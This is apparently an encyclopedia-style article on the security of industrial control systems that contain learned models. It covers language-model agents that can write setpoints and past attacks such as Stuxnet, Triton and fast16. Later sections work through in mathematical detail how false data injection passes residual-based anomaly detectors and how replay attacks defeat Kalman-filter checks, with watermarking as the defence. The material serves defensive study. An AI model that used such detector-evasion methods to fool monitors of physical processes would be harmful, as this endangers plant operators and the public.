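# Security of learned decision components in cyber-physical and industrial control systems

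## Industrial control systems and where learned models enter them

Industrial control systems are the computers, instruments and networks that run physical equipment such as power grids, refineries, water works and assembly lines. Engineers call these systems operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) of offices and data centres. The standard American reference, the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also includes building automation, transport systems and door-access systems in OT. Researchers call a system cyber-physical when its computers sense a physical process and act on it in a closed loop.

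For decades, engineers wrote the programs that ran a plant's control loops, and other engineers could read them. Plants now also use learned components, which are detectors, advisers or controllers whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Most research on attacking and defending control systems was developed for written programs. How much of it applies to a learned component depends on what the component reads, what it can change, and what equipment protects the plant when it errs.

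### The control loop

A single water tank is enough to show the parts. The tank is four metres tall and ten square metres in cross-section, customers draw 20 litres a second from it, and a pump refills it. The operators want the water at two metres. (All the tank's numbers are invented for illustration.)

A level sensor measures the height of the water. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint, which is the target value, here two metres, and computes a command for the pump. The pump is the actuator, the device that acts on the process. One of the simplest rules a controller can follow is proportional control:

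pump flow = 20 + 30 × (setpoint − measured level)

with the flow in litres per second, the levels in metres, and the pump limited to between 0 and 50 litres per second. At two metres the pump supplies exactly what customers draw. If the level drops to 1.5 metres the pump speeds up to 35 litres per second and the tank recovers. Each command changes the water, the water changes the next reading, and the reading changes the next command, so the loop is closed. In an open loop, by contrast, established settings determine the output, and in manual mode people do all the controlling.

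The rule works only as well as the sensor. Suppose the sensor sticks at 1.0 metre. The controller commands full flow, and the surplus of 30 litres per second raises the water by three millimetres every second. In 500 seconds the level climbs from 2 metres to 3.5, while the operator's screen still shows 1.0. At 3.5 metres a float switch, called the high-level trip, cuts power to the pump regardless of the controller's command. The trip shares no sensor or program with the control loop, so it still works when they fail. In a large plant, this job is done by a safety instrumented system, a separate controller that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit.

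### The layers of a plant

The tank's controller would normally be a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads its sensors, runs a stored program and sets its actuators many times a second. Engineers often write that program in ladder logic, a notation that looks like a relay wiring diagram.

A supervisory system sits above the PLCs. Utilities with equipment spread over a wide area use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which collects readings from remote sites and sends commands back. A refinery or power station, which occupies a single site, more often uses a distributed control system. Operators watch and adjust either kind through a human-machine interface, in practice a set of screens, and a database called a historian stores the readings over time. According to NIST, loops can also be nested so that one loop's output becomes another's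 setpoint, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. A water company might run an outer loop that raises the tank's target before the morning peak and lowers it at night.

The long-established Purdue Model sorts all this equipment into numbered levels. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, published guidance on AI in OT with partner agencies from North America, Europe and New Zealand. One table in the guidance places uses of AI on the Purdue levels. The version here is shortened and adds the tank.

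| Level | Equipment | In the tank example | Uses of AI at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump, float switch | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | The PLC that sets the pump speed | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | The operator's screen | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
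| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | The store of past level readings | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise | Business IT | Billing, demand planning | Language models and agents for business workflows; threat detection across OT and IT data |

The agencies say that predictive machine-learning models typically sit at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially working on data exported from the plant. They describe the entries as both established and potential uses and name no sites, so the table shows where models could be used but not how widely they are deployed. The table also groups models by where they run, which does not determine how much they can affect the process. A model on a business network with permission to change a setpoint has more influence over the tank than a fault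 detector inside the PLC, although the detector is three levels closer to the physical process.

### Availability, safety and old equipment

The usual worst case in an office is stolen data, while in a plant it is the loss of control over something heavy, hot, pressurised or toxic. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), course notes on the NIST guide, state that availability typically ranks first in OT, ahead of confidentiality. For example, very little happens if a stranger reads the tank's water level, but if the pump stops, customers empty the tank in under seventeen minutes.

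Losing the ability to monitor and control a machine can also disrupt other infrastructure, even if nobody damages the machine. NIST gives the example of a microwave link that a grid operator uses for supervision. When the link fails, the operator loses monitoring and control, and a large generating unit may go offline. The resulting imbalance can cause a blackout that disrupts pipelines, refineries and water treatment.

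Confidentiality still matters. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety documents stay valuable to an attacker for years. They also warn that a model trained on pressure or flow readings, which would once have been of only passing interest, can retain them in statistical form.

Recovering a plant or substation takes longer than wiping and reinstalling a laptop. Staff have to validate the state of devices, check the physical process and coordinate with the people responsible for safety, according to the SANS Institute, a cyber security training organisation. In its data, nearly half of incidents were detected within 24 hours, but almost one in five took more than a month to remediate. The traditional fallback is to run the plant by hand in the meantime, and NIST's guide calls for systems that can degrade from full automation to manual operation. But in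 a SANS poll of nearly 700 professionals, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026), only 15% said they were fully capable of sustaining critical operations manually for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know.

The same priorities explain why plants patch rarely. A software update usually requires a restart, which can stop the process, and a faulty update can do the same damage as an attacker. NIST therefore recommends installing patches quickly, but only after testing them under field conditions, on a separate test system if possible. Plants that lack a test system or have no maintenance shutdown due soon delay patching. Equipment also lasts a long time. Industrial Cyber's *New NIST SP 800-82r3 document published focusing on expansion in scope* quotes NIST's observation that owners improve or expand existing OT systems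 much more often than they design new ones. Learned components will therefore mostly be added to equipment whose designers did not plan for them.

### Four roles for a learned component

How a model's output is used matters most for security. The output can raise an alarm, inform a person, change a target or move an actuator.

A detector reads measurements or network traffic and raises an alarm when they depart from the pattern it learned. In the tank with the stuck sensor, a detector trained on normal operation could raise an alarm because the level reading had not changed after the pump ran at full speed for several minutes. Detectors suit levels 1 and 2, close to the equipment, and levels 4 and 5, where they can spot intruders. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that some modern PLCs already run small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, but they don't name an installation.

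Surveys suggest that detection is also the most common use of AI in plant security. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a third of the nearly 700 respondents to SANS's poll were deploying AI or automation tools to make up for staff shortages, most often for real-time threat and anomaly detection. In a Takepoint Research survey described in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 33.8% of respondents reported using AI for threat detection and alerting and 31.5% for network monitoring and anomaly detection. Nozomi sells such products and co-sponsored the survey. Both surveys' figures concern intruder detection and provide little information about models that monitor pumps and bearings.

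A learned model used as an adviser makes recommendations, and a person acts on them. Advisers fit naturally at level 3, where the historian's data are stored. The joint guidance mentions one kind already on the market, operator-facing devices with built-in models that predict how a grid's frequency will change. It also describes a fictional model meant to warn of generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The model has read-only access to plant data and recommends maintenance. If a recommendation is wrong, someone replaces a part too early or too late, but the error affects the machine only through that person's decision.

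A setpoint chooser removes that human decision but leaves the ordinary controller in place. The model picks the target, and the PLC moves the process toward it. Suppose the model sets the tank's target at 3.8 metres instead of 2.8. The PLC and the sensor both work correctly, and after about eleven minutes of proportional control the water reaches the float switch. The agencies' table has no entry for a model that chooses setpoints. The model may run at level 3, on the business network or in a cloud service, but its output is applied at level 2 or 1. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a review of language models in control systems, recommends this arrangement for language models, with a slow supervisor that adjusts goals and limits above a fast controller with proven stability. This is only a proposed architecture, and the evidence that plants let models write targets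 or commands comes from survey answers that do not distinguish targets from commands.

A direct controller drives the actuators itself, and some examples are documented at named plants. Yokogawa (2023), the Japanese automation company, announced with ENEOS Materials that a chemical plant in Japan would officially adopt a reinforcement-learning controller for a distillation column, after the controller had run the column for almost a year. The two companies call this the world's first formal adoption of its kind. According to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Yokogawa's AI Implemented at ENEOS Materials Chemical Facility*, an initial 35-day test covered tasks that experienced staff did by hand or that conventional control methods handled. The controller maintained product quality and liquid levels while making use of waste heat. It moves two valves and, according to Yokogawa's later *"A world's first"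 is now routine*, remains in everyday use.

A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated learning agents there run acid gas removal, which uses an amine solvent to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a three-phase rollout. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it, evaluated them, and then connected them to the existing production control system so that the plant's own safety functions stayed in force. Cook (2025) reports savings of 10 to 15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power.

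Those results rest largely on announcements by the vendor and its customers, though a year of operation and a kind of repeat order are better evidence than a demonstration. They are evidence that the controller can hold its level under ordinary conditions, including changes in weather, but not when an attacker chooses its inputs. Direct control of this kind also goes beyond the level 1 entry in the agencies' table, which describes models that classify conditions rather than policies that move valves.

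### How a learned controller turns readings into commands

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by letting it try actions and scoring the results. For the tank, an engineer would first decide what the controller observes (the level, its recent trend, perhaps the time of day) and what it can do (set the pump's speed). The engineer would then define the score, or reward, for each step, which might subtract both the squared distance of the level from two metres and a charge for electricity. The controller learns a policy, which is a function from observations to actions.

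Training starts with a poor policy. It acts, usually on a simulator, collects rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's internal numbers so that actions with good consequences become more likely. Consequences include later ones. The usual target is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next, and γ a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count a little less. Because of the later terms, a policy can learn to fill the tank before the morning peak, even though filling early costs electricity now.

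After training, the policy uses plain arithmetic to compute a pump speed from each new set of readings. If the policy is a neural network, it is harder for an engineer to inspect than the proportional rule, which has one gain, 30, and whose output anyone can work out at any level. The network may have many thousands of parameters, none of which means anything alone. The engineer's intentions appear only in the reward, so if the reward omits pump wear, the policy does not account for it.

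### How a language model comes to operate equipment

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Developers usually build some randomness into the choice of token, as CISA and ASD's ACSC note, so the same question can produce different answers.

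The model only generates text, and ordinary software around it connects that text to the pumps. The combination is called an agent. The software gives the model a description of the available tools, such as one that reads the historian and one that writes a setpoint. When the model generates text in the agreed format for a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. An agent in charge of the tank, asked to cut overnight pumping costs, might request the demand forecast, then yesterday's levels, and then a new target level of 1.6 metres. The model receives the operator's request, the manual, the maintenance log and the sensor readings as one sequence of text.

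Du and Chan put the arrangement into the notation of control theory. In slightly simplified form:

θ(tₖ) = Λ(D(tₖ), c(tₖ))

u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(tₖ)) until the next call at tₖ₊₁

Here D is the data available at time tₖ, when the software calls the model, c is the context, including any goals in plain language, and Λ is the language model. Its output θ is a set of parameters for the fast controller κ, which turns the current state x into a command u. For the tank, θ is the setpoint, κ is the proportional rule and u is the pump flow. The fast loop works in milliseconds and the language model in seconds to minutes, so the setpoint stays fixed between calls.

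Several problems of networked control recur when a model supplies the setpoints. The model takes time to answer, so each new setpoint is based on old readings. If a call times out, the old setpoint stays in force, as it would after a lost message. Hallucination, the generation of plausible but false output, needs separate treatment because the wrong value looks valid. Du and Chan write the model's output as the ideal value plus an error δ, and assume that large errors have a known, low probability. If that assumption holds, the loop should absorb most errors. For example, a setpoint error of 0.1 metres changes the pump command by 3 litres per second, and the water still settles near the right level.

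The result depends almost entirely on this assumption. A target of 3.8 metres differs from 2.8 by one digit, and token sampling alone does not guarantee that larger numerical errors are rarer. Du and Chan call the result a design template rather than a theorem, and identify the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

### How many plants have given a model a write path

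Unlike a setpoint chooser or a direct controller, an adviser has no write path, meaning any route by which a model's output can change a setpoint or command without a person retyping it. The most direct figures on how common such paths are come from a 2026 SANS Institute survey, reported in Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). It found that 37% of organisations have deployed or are piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the deployments already in operation, 26% have a path for sending data or commands into the control system, usually through the cloud. For another 26%, respondents did not know whether such a path existed.

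These answers are self-reported, and neither Help Net Security's account nor the webcast announcement, SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), gives a sample size. The poll of nearly 700 professionals was a different SANS survey. The webcast had a sponsor, and one of its two presenters was a marketing director from OPSWAT, a security vendor. As a rough guide to scale, multiplying 37% by 26% suggests that about one organisation in ten has a known write path, or fewer if the second question left out pilots.

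Other surveys give quite different totals. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI* (2026) summarises a Cisco survey of more than 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries, 61% of whom said they were actively deploying AI at scale. Cisco sells the networks such deployments need, which may explain some of the gap, but the breadth of its question may explain more. The survey covered industrial AI in general, including quality inspection, where a camera rejects faulty parts and no model influences a process setpoint. The narrower SANS question is more useful for studying the security of control systems.

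The quarter who were unsure may be the most telling figure. According to the SANS report, as relayed by Help Net Security, a typical system joins an AI platform, a cloud host and the automation vendor whose equipment it reaches, and no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. Each supplier can describe its own part correctly while the plant's owner still does not know whether the model can send commands to a pump. Similarly, Nozomi Networks reports that only 11.9% of respondents to the Takepoint survey had formally reviewed where a model's decisions could affect the physical process, the safety systems or plant operations.

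## How conventional control systems have been attacked

Attackers were changing setpoints, commands and controller programs long before any learned model could write to a control system. The best-documented cases span about twenty years and differ most in what the attackers altered.

### Controller programs and operator screens

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the standard example of an attack on a controller's program. The malware infected Siemens PLCs at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and changed their logic to run the centrifuges in ways that damaged them. It also recorded normal readings and replayed them during the sabotage, so the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

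An equivalent attack on the water tank would install a new program that runs the pump at full speed while the screen repeats yesterday's levels. The operator would have no reason to intervene, so only the independent float switch would stop the pump.

Intruders in a recent campaign in the United States made the same two alterations with much simpler methods. According to CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), they tampered with PLC project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, and falsified the data on operators' displays. A few victims suffered disruption and financial loss. The intruders used the vendors' own configuration software to connect to controllers that the owners had left reachable from the internet, so they did not need to find a software flaw (Help Net Security, *What stops attackers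 wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*).

### Commands and settings

Attackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 without needing to reprogram a controller. In December 2015, they took over workstations at electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers through the operators' own screens. A year later, malware at a transmission substation near Kyiv sent the opening commands itself, in protocols that substation equipment normally uses. The breakers opened because a legitimate operator could have sent the same commands. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that Dragos, an industrial security company, links both outages to a group it calls ELECTRUM.

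Valid commands can also destroy equipment. In an attack reported in the second quarter of 2026, an intruder at an Israeli food producer switched two sets of refrigeration valves to manual and fixed them open. Liquid carbon dioxide, the plant's refrigerant, flowed back into the compressors and wrecked them, because compressors are built to squeeze gas and liquid hardly compresses. Help Net Security reports that the intruder also locked the operators out by changing the central controller's credentials. The replacement compressors did not match the originals, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

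ThreatCluster's *The War Between Wars* describes an attack in which someone rewrote the setpoints, safety limits and valve positions for a set of cold rooms. The first sign was a temperature reading that showed the rooms warming, and the engineers expected to find a dead compressor. Plants often discover intrusions this way. In 30% of the incidents that Dragos handled in 2025, the investigation began when operational staff reported odd behaviour, not when a security tool raised an alert.

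### Safety systems

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, Triton, was built to load new code into the plant's Triconex safety controllers. The attempt went wrong, and the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, as designed. Investigators found the malware while looking into the shutdown.

Disabling a safety system does no immediate damage. If someone disconnects the tank's float switch, the level stays at two metres and nobody notices the lost protection until a sensor sticks or a second attack raises the water. The attackers behind Triton never reached that stage, so what they planned to do afterwards can only be inferred.

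IOActive's *Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (2026) describes one confirmed victim in the 2026 American campaign where intruders edited ladder logic to disable safety shutdown and alarm functions. Unsafe conditions could then develop without alerting anyone. The intruders were able to edit this logic remotely. The tank's float switch is not exposed to this attack because it has no program.

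### Engineering calculations

The oldest sabotage tool in this group, fast16, spread through Windows networks and corrupted the output of engineering simulation software rather than attacking a plant directly. Researchers at SentinelLabs disclosed it in 2026, although its core components date from 2005. In a passage quoted in Paganini's *Fast16*, they describe it as at least five years older than Stuxnet and the first operation of its kind.

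The malware contained just over a hundred pattern-matching rules for finding the code to alter, according to SecurityWeek. It then introduced small, systematic errors into the calculations through three mechanisms that Symantec identified. One operated only when the density in a simulated explosion or compression exceeded 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a level associated with compressed uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon. Another affected a calculation used only for high explosives. Engineers running other simulations would have been unlikely to notice a problem.

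Security Boulevard's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* (2026) reports that the malware was designed to spread across the network so that engineers who doubted a calculation and repeated it on a second computer would get the same tampered result, because that computer would be infected too.

The evidence about the victims is circumstantial. SentinelLabs named three software packages as possible targets of fast16, including LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate impacts and explosions. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) considers it plausible that Iran relied on such software in its nuclear work, and notes that Iranian scientists had publicly acknowledged using LS-DYNA. In Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), researchers infer that fast16 was actually used because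 its developers kept adding support for more versions of the targeted software, but they leave open what effect it had.

### How often attacks have physical consequences

The most useful public count is in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026), from the security vendor Waterfall Security Solutions and the incident repository ICS STRIVE. It lists 57 deliberate attacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. These consequences include production delays as well as damage and injuries. Ginter, Hale and Walhof use only public reports that they trust, and they say the true number is certainly higher.

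Most of the 57 incidents probably had little in common with Stuxnet. Ginter and colleagues include attacks that hit only office computers if they disrupted physical operations. Peterson (2026), in *Number of Cyber Incidents With a Physical Impact Down in 2025*, notes that 23 of the incidents were ransomware, 11 were by hacktivists and 3 were by nation states. Ginter and colleagues think most of the unattributed incidents were also ransomware.

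In earlier years, about 30% of incidents directly compromised OT. The same share would give about 17 attacks in 2025, but this estimate is weak because 65% of that year's public reports lacked enough detail to show how the attack had affected operations. The breakdown is no longer published. The headline claim that nation-state and hacktivist attacks doubled is also weak because the numbers are small, rising from 7 to 14. Peterson points out that nation-state attacks within that total fell from 6 to 3.

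The count excludes one serious attack because it caused no blackout. In December 2025, Russian attackers broke into more than 30 small wind and solar sites in Poland and a plant that supplied heat to nearly half a million customers. They disabled control equipment by corrupting firmware and deleting files, but power and heat continued to flow. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* calls the attacks a significant escalation and says that publicly reported attacks rarely affect both IT and physical industrial equipment.

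### Process knowledge as the scarce ingredient

Sending a write command to an industrial controller is easy, but Help Net Security argues that few attackers know which command will cause damage. The attackers at the food plant did know, and Kaspersky ICS CERT says they understood well how industrial refrigeration works and where its safety functions are weak.

The ZionSiphon malware was aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, and its first known sample dates from June 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Detect ZionSiphon Malware* (2026). It was meant to run only on computers in Israel that had water plant software. According to SecurityWeek, if a computer met both conditions, the malware would alter local configuration files to raise chlorine doses and pressure, then search the network for industrial devices.

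The malware never got as far as changing the chlorine and pressure. An error in its targeting check means that no computer can satisfy it, so the malware deletes itself. Even without the error, the function meant to change the chlorine and pressure only appends a block of text to a configuration file. The component that spreads the malware by USB stick works, but support for one industrial protocol is partial and for two others incomplete.

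ZionSiphon is weaker evidence that process knowledge is scarce than it first appears, because a programming mistake stopped it and its developers had chosen sensible quantities to attack. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* credits them with understanding how someone could disrupt a water plant, but they did not know which device controls the dose at a particular plant, how it stores the value, or what else would have to change before the water became dangerous. The unfinished code is consistent with that gap in knowledge, although it would look the same if they had run out of time.

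Attackers can also do many kinds of harm, such as stopping a production line, without understanding the process. An apparent ransomware attack closed Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for more than a month in 2025. Ginter and colleagues put the cost to the British economy at about $2.5 billion, and their figure for Stuxnet is $2 to 3 billion. An attacker does need to understand a chosen machine to destroy it while its operators see nothing wrong.

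Dragos reports that several state-aligned groups spent 2025 collecting that knowledge, mapping control loops by taking configuration and alarm files from engineering workstations. One group scanned American operator screens, motor drives, meters and gateways in an order that suggested it was tracing whole loops, though Dragos found no successful break-in. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Dragos researchers say this mapping removes the last practical barrier between access and physical harm. However, Dragos sells protection against such groups, and an attacker who has mapped a loop still has more to do before controlling it. Attackers have also begun to ask language models for the knowledge they lack.

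### An attack space with three axes

To compare attacks this different, it helps to ask what each one required. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, place attacks in a space with three axes:

- model knowledge, meaning what the attacker knows beforehand about the plant, the controller and the anomaly detector;
- disclosure resources, meaning which measurements and commands the attacker can read during the attack;
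- disruption resources, meaning which measurements and commands the attacker can alter or block, along with any direct physical access to the process.

They write the alteration of data as

ũ = u + Γᵘbᵘ

ỹ = y + Γʸbʸ

Here u is the command the controller computes, and ũ is the command that reaches the actuator. The true measurement is y, and ỹ is the measurement that reaches the controller. The attacker adds the vectors bᵘ and bʸ, and the binary matrices Γᵘ and Γʸ select the channels the attacker can alter. An attack succeeds if it drives the plant's state out of a defined safe set.

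For the tank, suppose the attacker subtracts 0.5 metres from every level reading. The proportional rule becomes

pump flow = 20 + 30 × (2 − (level − 0.5))

which equals the customers' 20 litres per second when the true level is 2.5 metres. The water therefore settles half a metre too high, while the screen shows exactly two metres. If the safe set is every level below 3.5 metres, this attack fails. Subtracting 1.6 metres would push the true level towards 3.6, and the float switch would cut the power on the way.

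A bias injection attack adds a constant error to data. It requires limited knowledge of the system model and no ability to read data. Eavesdropping only reads data, so it cannot disturb the process. Denial of service blocks data and requires neither model knowledge nor the ability to read data. A covert attack is undetectable, but it requires full model knowledge and access to every channel.

To carry out a replay attack, an attacker must be able to read and alter data, but needs no knowledge of the plant if they control all the measurements, because a recording of normal operation already looks normal. If some sensors are not compromised, their readings may contradict the recording, so the attacker must know enough about the plant to avoid affecting those readings. Teixeira and colleagues treat the physical damage separately from the concealment, and the knowledge needed to cause the damage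 depends on the plant. Stuxnet combined replay with a fair amount of knowledge about both the equipment and the software.

They place only Stuxnet in their space, so the other positions in this table are inferences from the published accounts.

| Case | Model knowledge | Ability to read data | Ability to alter data or commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | High | Yes, it recorded normal readings | Controller logic and displayed readings |
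| Ukraine, 2015 and 2016 | Moderate: which breakers to open | Yes in 2015, through operators' screens | Breaker commands |
| Triton | High for the safety controllers, unclear for the process | Unclear | Attempted on the safety controllers |
| fast16 | High, but of weapons physics, not a plant | None needed | Simulation results only |
| Israeli food plant | High for refrigeration | Probably, through the controller | Valve positions, setpoints and safety limits |
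| Polish energy sites | Low for the process | Little needed | Availability of control equipment |
| ZionSiphon | Some | Scanning only, after a check it could not pass | Intended, never achieved |

Attempts to read data from industrial devices are much more common than attempts to alter it, at least on the open internet. Between September and November 2025, Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read industrial device registers, aimed at 14,426 addresses. All the attempts to write came from a single machine.

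The mathematical model contains only a plant, a controller and an anomaly detector, and it fits two of the cases badly. fast16 targeted the engineers' calculations before any command or measurement existed, and Triton targeted a safety system, which the model does not include. Stuxnet fits more easily because a changed program affects the plant in the same way as a changed command.

### Six assumptions to test

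The equations also rest on assumptions that are common in work on conventional control systems. Learned components put six of them in doubt.

1. The control logic is fixed. Teixeira and colleagues let the attacker change signals, while the controller's own equations stay the same throughout. Stuxnet had already shown that attackers could rewrite a conventional controller's program.

2. Small input errors have small effects. Their controller is linear, like the tank's proportional rule within the pump's range, so doubling an error in a measurement doubles its contribution to the command.

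3. Measurements carry no instructions. A measurement in these equations is a list of numbers. A false level can lead the tank's controller to the wrong pump speed, but it cannot give the controller a new goal.

4. The attacker needs plant knowledge and network access. The food plant and ZionSiphon support the first half for precise physical damage, although ransomware crews manage to stop production without it. In every case above, the attackers also had to get their commands or code onto the victim's computers.

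5. An untampered component is harmless. Teixeira and colleagues call the system's behaviour nominal when there are no faults and nobody has altered a command or a measurement, and they suppose that the designer has made the controller perform acceptably under those conditions. On this view, security problems begin with interference from outside.

6. Operators and protective checks are independent of what they check. The anomaly detector in the equations sits beside the controller and sees the same measurements, so whoever falsifies one input falsifies the other. Stuxnet's operators watched replayed readings, and an engineer checking a fast16 result on a second infected computer would have got the same wrong answer.

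## Attacks that deceive the measurements without raising an alarm

The water tank has a single level sensor, so if the sensor gives a false reading, the operator has no other reading to check it against. A power grid has more meters than its operators strictly need, and control centres use the extra readings to find inconsistencies. This check was designed to catch broken meters, and an attacker can get past it by altering several readings at once so that all the readings remain consistent.

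### How a control centre checks its meters

Software in the control centre computes a state estimate, the best reconstruction of the grid's condition from noisy readings and a model. The main unknowns are voltage angles, which describe how far the alternating voltage at each node, or bus, runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. In a common simplification called the DC power flow model, the power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. The readings then depend linearly on the unknowns:

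z = Hx + e

Here z contains the m readings, x contains the n unknown angles, and e contains the meter errors. The matrix H describes which lines connect which buses and how readily each line carries power.

Suppose three buses are joined in a triangle. One is the reference, with angle zero, and the others have angles x₁ and x₂. In convenient units, the meters on the three lines read x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). There are three readings for two unknowns, so one reading is redundant.

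The estimator chooses the angles that fit the readings best in the least-squares sense:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives precise meters more weight. With three equally precise meters this works out as x̂₁ = (2z₁ + z₂ + z₃)/3 and x̂₂ = (z₁ + 2z₂ − z₃)/3.

The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the difference between the readings and the values the estimate predicts. The control centre raises an alarm when the residual is too large. To test this, each squared residual is divided by its meter's error variance, and the results are added up. If the meter errors follow a normal distribution, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so engineers can set the threshold for any false-alarm rate they choose. In the triangle, a 5% rate gives a threshold of 3.84.

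### False data that fits

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this test has a blind spot. Suppose the attacker adds a vector a = Hc to the readings, for any c. The new estimate and residual are

x̂′ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

r′ = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The estimate shifts by exactly c but the residual stays the same, so if the original readings passed the test, the false ones also pass, however large c is.

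In the triangle, let the true angles be 1.0 and 0.6, so the meters (ignoring noise) read 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. An attacker who wants to make the second angle appear 0.2 higher sets c = (0, 0.2) and adds (0, 0.2, −0.2) to the readings. They become 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, the same as those from a healthy grid with angles 1.0 and 0.8.

An attacker who changes only the second meter, adding (0, 0.2, 0), produces readings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4. These are inconsistent because the third should equal the first minus the second. The estimator fits angles of 1.067 and 0.733, and the residual changes by (−0.067, 0.067, 0.067). If the meters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, the test statistic rises to about 33, far above the threshold of 3.84.

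The attacker therefore has to control the right combination of meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter prove that any set of more than m − n meters is enough, or any two in the triangle. On real grids, an attacker can succeed with fewer meters than this bound suggests, because each meter involves only a few buses. In simulations of a standard 300-bus test system with 1,122 meters, the attacker could usually put a chosen error into one chosen angle by compromising 10 meters.

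They also describe a generalised attack that uses the small errors the test tolerates. In the triangle, an attacker could shift one meter by up to about 0.068 and stay below the threshold, if noise is again ignored. A test that remembers past residuals makes this harder to sustain. Alalem Albustami, Taha and Bou-Harb (2025), in *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids*, compare the chi-squared test with one such method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM detector, which computes

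sₖ = max(0, sₖ₋₁ + gₖ − b)

where gₖ is the current test statistic and b an allowance for ordinary noise. An attack that holds g at 3 in the triangle never reaches 3.84, but with b = 1.5 it adds 1.5 to the sum at every reading, and a threshold of 15 would catch it after eleven. CUSUM gives no help against a = Hc, which leaves nothing extra to add up.

The attack is still difficult to carry out. According to Liu, Ning and Reiter, the attacker must know the grid's current configuration, which changes with daily maintenance and unplanned outages, and must tamper with meters that are often in protected substations. Experienced operators may also notice something odd. None of the attacks on real plants described earlier falsified a state estimate in this way.

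### Replay attacks and watermarks

Replaying recorded readings, as Stuxnet did, requires less knowledge than constructing false ones. A residual test can catch a replay in some control loops but not others, and Mo and Sinopoli worked out when it can for a standard linear design. In that design, a Kalman filter predicts each new reading from the last estimate and the last command, then corrects the estimate by a gain K times the prediction error. The controller multiplies the corrected estimate by a fixed gain L to get the command. The matrices A, B and C describe how the plant evolves, how commands affect it and what the sensors measure.

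Let dₖ be the gap between the filter's prediction now and its prediction at the same point in the recording. The readings are identical in both cases, so they cancel, which leaves

dₖ₊₁ = (A + BL)(I − KC)dₖ

If this matrix is stable, the gap shrinks to zero. The residuals then match those in the recording, which raised no alarm. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021), which restates the result, calls the detector completely useless in this case. If the matrix is unstable, the gap grows until the test detects the replay.

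Mo and Sinopoli's remedy is a watermark, a small random signal Δu that the defender adds to each command and keeps secret. The gap then follows

dₖ₊₁ = (A + BL)(I − KC)dₖ + B(Δuₖ − Δu′ₖ)

where Δu′ is the watermark in force when the attacker made the recording. The two random signals differ, so the gap never settles. In the water tank, the defender might speed the pump up by 5 litres a second for a randomly chosen minute. The level should rise by about 30 millimetres. A replayed recording shows no such rise, or shows one at the wrong time.

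The watermark makes the plant run slightly worse, because it pushes the pump away from the best command even when nobody is attacking. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats the choice of signal as an optimisation problem that balances detection against this loss of performance. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) describes earlier work that reduces the loss by applying the watermark periodically.

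### Covert and zero-dynamics attacks

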